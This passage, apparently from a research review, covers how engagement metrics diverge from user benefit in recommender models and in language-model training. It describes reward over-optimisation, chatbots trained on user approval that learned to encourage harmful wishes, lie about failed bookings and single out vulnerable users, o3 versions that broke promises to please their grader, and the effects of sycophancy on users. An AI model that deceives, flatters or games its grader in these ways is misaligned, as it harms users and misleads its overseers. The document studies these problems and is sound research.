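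The last column is probably closer to everyday experience, because gripping videos are often good too. Utility and session length rise together until p = 0.5, so a team that surveyed its users early on would have correctly found that longer sessions went with happier users. Above 0.5, utility falls while sessions keep getting longer. The user quits only when p is just under 0.9, by which point the average session is almost 19 items long.

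### Why session data cannot settle the matter

The formula for session length is symmetric in p and q, so swapping them changes nothing that the company can observe within a session. Take v = 6 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 wants ten items, watches eleven on average and gets a utility of 49. With the two values swapped, the user wants two items, still watches eleven on average and gets a utility of 1. The full distribution of session lengths is the same in both cases, so collecting more of this data would not help the company distinguish them.

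The company in this model has no profit motive and wants to make users as happy as possible. But it observes only what they do, and it assumes that people who stay longer benefit more, which would be true if p were zero. A well-meaning outsider would make the same mistake, for example by writing a browser plug-in that reorders the feed according to what the user clicks. Advertising revenue may well worsen the problem on real platforms, but the problem arises in the model without it, so removing it would not be enough.

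Even without impulse, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching when one short video would have answered their question. With p = 0, W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user watches ten items and gets a utility of 5. If the company switches to content with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, the user watches twenty items and gets 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it is either more compulsive, or longer-lasting and less valuable per item.

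They also prove that maximising session length comes close to maximising utility if no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. A company therefore needs to know which kind of content it has, and the paper suggests several ways to find out.

One way to estimate p is to ask people how many items they meant to watch. If they wanted ten and watched fourteen, the surplus of four implies p = 0.8. In the last column of the table, users are happiest at p = 0.5, where they watch one item more than they intended, so the aim should not be to eliminate surplus viewing.

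Another approach is to ask users for a rating after each session and compare the ratings with session length. In the model, ratings eventually fall as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rise if q is greater than p. This needs far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey.

Changes to the interface can also help identify compulsive content. Some apps insert a reminder to take a break, which gives users held only by impulse a chance to leave. Users who are still interested will scroll past it, so a burst of departures just after the reminder suggests that the content is compulsive. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching on impulse. If turning it on increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably the more compulsive of the two. This inference depends on the designer being right about how autoplay affects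 people, which the data alone cannot confirm.

### Trust that bad recommendations use up

The user in this model knows from the start what a visit is worth, so they learn nothing from bad experiences. Other models treat trust as a quantity that falls with each disappointment. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2018) describes a person who earns a fixed reward whenever a friend buys a product on their advice. Trust is the probability that the friend follows the advice, and each failure multiplies it by a fixed fraction. If the probability starts at 0.6 and each failure cuts it by a tenth, it falls to 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.35, after five failures.

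If nothing restores trust, the recommender's total expected reward is finite even with an endless supply of products. It is also finite if every success restores trust completely. After each success, there is some chance that trust shrinks too quickly for the friend ever to follow another recommendation, and eventually this happens. In a simulation by Dütting and colleagues, trust started at 0.5 and fell by about a third with each failure, and the recommender could expect about five successes in total.

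How much this matters depends on how forgiving people are. With those numbers, the chance of permanent failure after each success is about one in six. With a starting trust of 0.6 and a loss of a tenth, the chance is about one in 1,600, so the recommender could expect about 1,600 successes before permanent failure. The theorem guarantees that trust eventually runs out, but if the user is forgiving, the product may no longer exist by then.

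In both of these versions, the best strategy is to recommend everything, since waiting gains nothing. Holding back helps only if trust recovers during silence. Suppose each product the recommender skips raises the friend's trust by 5%, up to the original level. Skipping three products then repairs one failure, because 0.9 × 1.05³ is slightly more than 1. A recommender who suggests every fourth product therefore has full trust each time, and the total reward grows without limit. Recommending every fifth product is a little wasteful. Recommending every second or third is much worse, because trust never fully recovers and the total reward is again finite.

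Dütting and colleagues connect this to "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking advertisements on web pages, and suggest that showing fewer advertisements may earn more in the long run. But the recommender in their model can only control when it shows a recommendation. A real platform can also look for better items to recommend, so it has less need to withhold recommendations.

In *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025) model a user with a state between 0 and 1, which they describe as happiness with the system. The company observes clicks but not this state. The chance of a click is the item's appeal multiplied by the state. After each item, the state moves part of the way towards a level specific to that item, which is low for clickbait and high for good content.

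Suppose the state starts at 1. Clickbait has an appeal of 0.5, and each piece moves the state a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.2, while good items have an appeal of 0.3 and keep the state at 1. Ten pieces of clickbait then get 3.6 clicks on average, compared with 3 for ten good items. A test that stopped there would favour clickbait, even though good items collect more clicks in total by the seventeenth item. In the long run, users click on 30% of the good items and 10% of the clickbait.

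A longer test would fix this example, but maximising long-run clicks is still not the same as treating people well. Khosravi and colleagues show that when a user's goodwill depends only on the latest item, the schedule that gets the most clicks either repeats one item or alternates between two. If clickbait lowers goodwill to 0.5 and a good item restores it to 1, showing only good items produces 30 clicks per hundred shown, and alternating produces 32.5. The click-maximising policy then uses good items to restore people's goodwill so that the next clickbait item gets more clicks.

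This model has the most direct empirical basis of any in this section. Its equation for the state follows experiments at Google by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who showed randomly chosen users different mixes of advertisements and tracked how their click rates changed. Extending the equation to recommended posts and videos is an assumption, since the experiments covered only advertisements.

### Niche tastes and patient platforms

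People can also lose out when they choose sensibly and keep trusting the service. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that shows two items on each visit. The user picks the better one, or neither. Popular items have the same moderate value for everyone. Niche items have a very high value for a few people and a slightly negative one for the rest, and the platform does not know who those few people are.

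Suppose a popular item is worth 1 more than doing something else, apart from random variation between items. One user in twenty is a fan of the niche type and values it at 19, while the others value it at −1. If the platform shows two popular items, people pick one of them on 84% of visits. If it replaces one with a niche item, the users who aren't fans pick something on only about 76% of visits. The fan now picks something almost every time, but this adds at most 16 percentage points for one user in twenty, too little to offset the drop among the others. Engagement counts every pick equally, however much the user values the item.

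Besbes and colleagues prove that for any given level of patience, if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items forever, and so never learns who the fans are. Their alternative policy starts with one item of each type and updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan. If that estimate falls below its starting value, the policy switches to two popular items.

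The table compares this policy with one that shows only popular items, when a popular item is worth 1. Patience is the weight of each visit relative to the one before, so a platform with a patience of 0.99 gives a visit about 70 visits from now half the weight of the current one.

| Patience | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
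| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Exploring reduces engagement early, while the platform is still learning what each person likes, but it benefits fans for as long as they keep visiting. Besbes and colleagues therefore claim that a patient platform can have "the best of both worlds", with both engagement and utility close to their highest possible levels. In further simulations, which did not assume that the platform knows how tastes are distributed, a similar policy again gave users much more utility while reducing engagement very little.

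This result is more hopeful than that of Kleinberg and colleagues' model because the platform doesn't need to measure utility. Users here are never impulsive, so when fans keep choosing niche items, their choices are good evidence of what they value. The policy would work less well if the niche items were compulsive instead of valuable, because the platform would then identify the users most likely to be hooked and keep showing them the same thing. A platform that launched only what raises engagement would still reject the better policy, though by a margin of only 0.12% at a patience of 0.99.

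### Users who steer the algorithm

Many people know that their clicks shape what they see next, and some act on it. Someone may enjoy a post but not click on it, to avoid being shown more like it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm. The user then chooses to respond either naively, by clicking on whatever they like at the moment, or strategically, by considering how their clicks will affect their future feed.

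In the main example, a platform sorts films into horror and comedy, and sorts users into those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy and those who watch everything. A woman might like 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classes her as someone who watches everything and gives her an even mix, of which she likes 45%. If she ignores the comedies, it classes her as a horror fan and shows her almost only horror, and she likes nearly 80% of her feed.

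The platform benefits too, because it gets more clicks. In this example, strategic behaviour never lowers the number of clicks when the algorithm is fixed. A high click rate can therefore occur alongside low trust. The woman clicks more because she doesn't expect the platform to interpret her honest reactions correctly.

The company's records can mislead it when it considers changing its algorithm. They suggest that a user would never click on comedies, which is false. Suppose the company plans to show fewer toxic films, and most of the horror films she likes count as toxic. The company would predict from its records that she will click less, but she might start clicking on the comedies she had been avoiding. Cen and colleagues construct a case in which the company predicts a loss from such a change but would actually gain. They also prove that even a tiny change to the algorithm can make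 predictions from old data almost as wrong as possible.

A more detailed model of users does not reliably solve this. It can take away the trick people were using to get a decent feed and push them towards behaviour that is worse for both them and the platform. Switching to signals that people don't consciously control does not help for long either. For example, a company might measure how long users pause over each post instead of relying on likes, but once users learn of this, they start to scroll past things on purpose.

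Cen and colleagues define a *trustworthy* algorithm by two conditions. The user must have nothing to gain from acting strategically, and a user who acts naively must receive at least a certain level of benefit. The second condition is necessary because a platform that showed only videos everybody hates would meet the first. Cen and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a property of the algorithm and deliberately leave out users' perceptions, which can differ from it, for example when people keep acting strategically long after an algorithm has improved.

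They suggest offering people a choice of several feeds and ways to correct the algorithm directly. Many users seem to adapt their behaviour to online platforms. In a later laboratory experiment by Cen and others, over half did so consciously.

More recent work considers people who hold back in order to protect their own views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, place a person's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. After each click, the new opinion is

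α × original opinion + β × latest opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended content.

When a person doesn't click, their opinion drifts back towards their original one. For example, suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.3, and the platform keeps recommending articles at +1 to a person who starts at −1, firmly against some proposal. If they click every time, their opinion settles at about −0.14. If they click less and less, it returns to −1, but by then they have stopped using the recommendations. They could instead cut back only while their opinion is further from the original than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, they end up no higher than −0.7 and still get some benefit from the platform.

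Whether such a person is better off depends on how much they care about keeping their original opinion compared with enjoying the content. The model treats every change of mind as a loss, which is reasonable for someone worn down by repetition but odd for someone persuaded by a good argument. In the model, engagement can also decline because the user is wary of the platform, and a company might mistake this for boredom with the topic.

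### When unhappy users leave

Averages over current users can improve simply because dissatisfied people leave. Suppose 50 users rate a service 8 out of 10 and another 50 rate it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the second group then leave, the average rises to 6.67, although nobody's opinion has changed. Even if the service gets worse and every remaining user lowers their rating by half a point, the average is 6.17, still higher than the original 6. Following the same people over time avoids this error, because the 75 who stayed already had an average of 6.67 before the others left.

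Engagement per user has the same weakness. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, q is 0.5 and the value of an item rises from 1 to 1.7 as p goes from 0 to 1. The value of users' alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. At p = 0, everyone visits and watches two items on average. At p = 0.5, a fifth of users have left, but the rest watch three items on average, so total viewing is higher. At p = 0.8, the average visitor watches six items, but 96% of the original users have left. The people with the best alternatives leave first, so the data increasingly come from people with worse ones. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking the number of active users alongside their engagement.

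Even a randomised test that measures departures directly can mislead. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that new users join at a steady rate. Some existing users leave each period, and poor recommendations make them more likely to leave. On a scale from 0 to 1, recommendation quality is 0.75 for one group of users and 0.25 for another. A new algorithm raises the lower figure to about 0.44 and reduces the higher one to about 0.70.

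| | Old algorithm | One-period test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The test succeeds on both measures, and the total number of users rises for two periods. The total then declines, falls below its old level by the seventh period and ends up 3.5% lower. The decline comes late because users in the stronger group normally stay for a long time, so a small increase in their rate of leaving takes many periods to have its full effect. The improvement for the weaker group shows up almost at once because those users come and go quickly.

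The problem in this example comes from the test's population, which the old algorithm assembled, and not from the metrics themselves. Ma proves that average quality and the number of users always move in the same direction in the long run. The result would reverse in a follow-up long enough for the population to change, as it did for the version of Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms. Ma expects the problem mainly on mature services that people can join and leave freely. It would not arise in a company's internal system with a fixed set of users, or on a monopoly that people use whatever its quality.

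### What the models assume

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self as the real person and count only its preferences. Most people would accept this in the potato chip example. It is less clear that they should accept it for someone who planned to spend the evening studying, watched comedy instead and doesn't regret it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that people know what a visit is worth before they make it. Under this assumption, the user in the example quits exactly when utility reaches zero, and the platform can never leave anyone worse off than if they had stayed away. A user who overestimates the value of the next visit can end up worse off. At p = 0.9, with v fixed at 1.5, that user would watch 19 items and lose 4 units of utility per session, while the company's figures would be better than ever. Habits would have a similar effect. The model leaves them out, though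 the paper cites research suggesting that habit formation plays a major part in excessive use.

The rules for trust are also simplified for convenience. Nobody has shown that each failure reduces a user's trust by the same fraction. One shocking recommendation may do more harm than twenty dull ones, and people may blame the seller or the author instead of the platform. Dütting and colleagues also count every product that the friend doesn't buy as a failure, although people often ignore good advice because they lack the money or time.

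The models differ in how much control users have. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users cannot stop scrolling, while in Cen and colleagues' model, they know exactly how the algorithm works and plan every click. This difference affects how a company should interpret its click data, because impulsive users click on more than they want and strategic users click on less. The same person could do both in one evening, but no model in this group includes both behaviours.

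The main limitation of these models is that they contain numbers nobody has measured on a working platform. For most feeds, the value of p, the share of users with strong niche tastes and the speed at which silence repairs trust are all unknown. The models show that engagement can rise while benefit falls under plausible conditions, but not how often this happens. Several of them could also explain the same observation. If clicks on political news fall by a tenth, readers may have lost trust, be steering the feed, be guarding their opinions or be tired of politics, or the keenest readers may have left. Click records alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A company would have to ask its users, including those who left, or change the feed for a random group of users and wait to see the effect.

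## Training experiments with language models

Researchers training a language model in a laboratory can record both the metric and some measure of the target value, and so see the two diverge during training. A platform's records do not allow this comparison, because they do not show how much users gained from a visit. Other experiments have tested how talking to a chatbot designed to please people affects them.

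### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known curves are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used its ratings of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

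They tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more common. In both cases the researchers measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, which starts at zero, closely followed these formulas:

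best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces them. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would not know the peak had passed. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

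Larger proxies and more ratings gave better gold scores, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence raised the gold score no more than stopping early did. Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings during training should help more. If a company does this k times and α and β stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score higher by βd log k. The paper derives this result but does not test it.

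The paper attributes most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold standard is itself a model. The researchers point out that human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and the experiment leaves this error out. If the gold model gave flattering answers high scores, a flattering chatbot could score well on both measures and the curves would show no gap. A company can expect a similar peak in its own training, but it cannot use these curves to locate it, and the true peak may come earlier than any model-based score suggests.

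The same problem occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline in quality and might have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the original model as separate budgets. A company can adjust both, by collecting more ratings or optimising less.

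### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Questions with a known answer can be scored without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They logged correctness separately, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

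During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the correctness score stayed near zero. The two were almost uncorrelated. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model had stopped answering most of them. It gave a properly formatted yes or no to 90% of the questions before training and 11% afterwards. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words.

The set-up caused part of this. Sahoo and Shenk cut every response off at 256 tokens, or word fragments. The reward favoured responses longer than this limit, and the model was supposed to give its yes or no at the end. They could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of space. When it did answer the test questions, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test, only one answer in five was right.

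The correctness score was a poor way to detect the failure, because a model that never answers averages about zero on it, the same as a model that guesses at random. The published percentages imply that the score on the test questions fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.04 afterwards, even though the model had become nearly useless. Anyone who tracks a target value alongside a metric therefore also needs to check that the measure of the target would detect the likely failures.

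No sensible company would use so crude a reward, and a longer limit might have prevented much of the collapse. But the temptation to reward visible signs of expertise extends beyond rewards this crude. In one test, every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's responses passed an automatic check of its form, but checking whether the cases existed required searching a legal database.

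### Training on users' approval

Some developers want to train chatbots directly on ratings from users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training made the approved kinds of answer more likely.

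| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Silence about an error the user could not see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
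| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations.

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a minority of "gameable" users, whose approval the chatbot could win by harmful means. Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else proper advice. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding none that involved a gameable user.

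Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same as the original model's, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour, with mixed results. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

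No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the setting for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The experiments cannot predict how often a real chatbot would behave this way, but they show that a small group with misleading ratings can change how a chatbot treats that group while the averages stay good. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations has many background details it could use to tell users apart. The experiments also suggest that having a language model review conversations of the kind used in training is a better check than a general benchmark. The reviewing model recognised the more blatant harm, though it often missed subtle steering. The paper appeared about half a year before the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

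### Siding with the grader

A model can also do what its developers want only because its grader, the process that scores its output, rewards that behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike, and no metric can distinguish them.

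The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested whether a model followed the grader's preferences or users' preferences when the two conflicted. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tended to write in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences over those of users.

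The method depends on the conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also tried the full method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified that party each time.

The researchers then applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Results changed little in comparisons that did not involve the grader. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The documents attributed one preference to the grader and the opposite one to OpenAI's leadership.

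| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's good behaviour also depended on the grader. It kept its promise 91% of the time when the grader gave honesty high scores, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

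These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the public version of o3. They come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects on behaviour. The earlier version broke promises much less often than usual whichever preference the grader had, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and a chatbot trained on conversations might respond differently.

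In deployed systems, this kind of gap can exist before anyone can measure it. Suppose a support chatbot learns to satisfy an automatic grader that rewards accurate, polite answers. Its makers would see nothing wrong until they met a case where the grader rewarded something other than what the customer wanted. This run suggests that, by then, longer training might have made the chatbot more likely to give the answer the grader rewards.

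### Flattery and the people who receive it

Simulated users cannot show how flattery affects real ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common flattery is. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

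They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute from the Reddit forum, again one where the community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. One of these also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points, on scales that run to 7.

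| | Imagined dispute, warmth varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

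Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After sycophantic replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after critical ones.

These results depend on what the researchers compared with flattery. According to the instructions in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the live chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from dislike of being criticised. Nobody had judged the disputes in the live chat, so some participants may have been right not to change their minds. The researchers also measured whether people intended to return after one session, not whether they did.

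In the longest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks about questionable personal choices, such as neglecting sleep.

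People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it and found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt others understood them. The study therefore found a small harm over three weeks, using topics chosen to bring it out.

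In another of the five studies, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If a company let users pick a chatbot's personality, many would probably choose a sycophantic one.

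Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people readier to apologise. But the two studies measured different things, and Cheng and colleagues also report that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which would make the difference between flattery and neutrality look smaller.

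In user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted a deliberately objective chatbot less than an ordinary one (average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. The ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from two sycophantic versions. A company that starts from an ordinary chatbot may therefore gain little trust by adding flattery, but lose some by making the chatbot more objective. The four chatbots averaged between 3.28 and 3.57 exchanges, so message counts would barely have distinguished them.

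### Felt trust and deserved trust

Questionnaires measure *felt trust*, which can differ from *deserved trust*, the trust that a system's performance would justify. When a service gets worse and its users notice, both fall, and the company can detect the problem with a survey. In the imagined disputes, felt trust was higher for the replies that served people worse. So were ratings of quality and the intention to return, which means the usual signs of a good product were all misleading.

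People in this position may be reasoning sensibly from biased evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in which facts people see, even when every fact is true. Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind a set of number sequences. They suspect that each number is two more than the last, but the rule allows any increasing sequence. A sycophantic chatbot offers 4, 6, 8 and then 11, 13, 15. Both sequences fit the real rule, but the chatbot has picked them to match the person's guess.

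A user who assumes that the examples are a random selection will treat each match as strong evidence. If only one in ten of the sequences allowed by the real rule would also fit the guess, each match multiplies the user's odds in favour of the guess by ten. Three matches turn odds of 100 to 1 against the guess into 10 to 1 in favour, although the user has learned nothing about whether it is correct. In the paper's rule-discovery experiment, the confidence of people who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, though individual changes varied widely.

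Making people trust an AI less does not necessarily protect them from its influence. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result in its title. A company that added a label and then saw trust fall in its user survey could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

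Some people notice flattery and lose trust because of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 1.29% of the discussions, users reported a problem with trust, because they learned nothing from praise that the chatbot would give to anything. Others welcomed the support. People who join such discussions have already noticed the flattery, so this share doesn't measure how many ordinary users notice it.

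## Long-running experiments inside companies

A company can change its product for a random group of users and follow them for months or years. Outsiders can rarely do this, so much of the evidence on slow reactions to engagement optimisation comes from companies' own tests. Most company tests, however, are short. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They estimate that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

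### Why a two-week test can have the wrong sign

Users take time to notice a change and adjust to it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, which analyses two long experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, describes two common patterns. In a *novelty effect*, people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, so an early gain shrinks. In a *primacy effect*, the benefits appear only once people are familiar with the feature, so the gain grows. Both patterns can change the size of the result without reversing its direction. The direction reverses when a change has two opposite effects and the slower one is larger.

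Suppose a new ranking formula lets in more clickbait, and people immediately view 1% more posts per visit. Some gradually tire of the feed, and visits eventually fall by 2%. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily active users. If visits follow the same pattern, and the remaining gap halves every month, the results are as follows.

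| Time since the change | Views per visit | Visits | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +1% | 0 | +1% |
| 2 weeks | +1% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| 1 month | +1% | −1% | 0 |
| 3 months | +1% | −1.8% | −0.8% |
| Long run | +1% | −2% | −1% |

A team that decided after two weeks would launch the new formula. Testing it on ten times as many people would only give the team a more precise estimate of a temporary gain.

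When unhappy users leave, as in the earlier examples, an average over active users can hide the loss for even longer. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a streaming service that inserts advertisements between programmes, made by adding artificial effects to real click records from 41,768 users. The service lost clicks overall because users were leaving faster, even though ad clicks per active user rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal. The researchers, most of whom work at Huawei, added the departures to the data, so the simulation is not evidence that advertisements drive people away.

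### How Google measured what users learn

The best-documented method for measuring users' slow reactions comes from Google's search advertising team. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why they could not just run an ordinary test for longer. Showing people different ads has a large immediate effect on clicks, and this effect shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. These shifts can be bigger than the effect of user learning over the same period. The team tried to correct for them statistically and found it "basically impossible".

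They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see the normal product, and the team checks that they behave alike.
2. One group sees a changed product, for example one with more ads, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups see the same product again, and the team compares them.

In the third step, any difference between the groups must come from the months before. Suppose people in the normal group click on 100 of every 1,000 ads, and people who saw extra ads in the earlier months click on 95. Then the extra ads made the second group 5% less likely to click.

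This design gives the team no results until the test is over, so they added a second comparison. Each day they draw a fresh group from a large pool of users who almost always see the normal product, and show that group the changed product for that day only. On the sixtieth day, the long-running group is seeing the changed product for the sixtieth time and the fresh group for the first. The difference in their clicks shows how much the long-running group has learned so far.

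Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, published results for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. After each change, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. They found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to, drove this shift. Poor ads made people less likely to click ("ads blindness"), and good ads made them more likely to ("ads sightedness").

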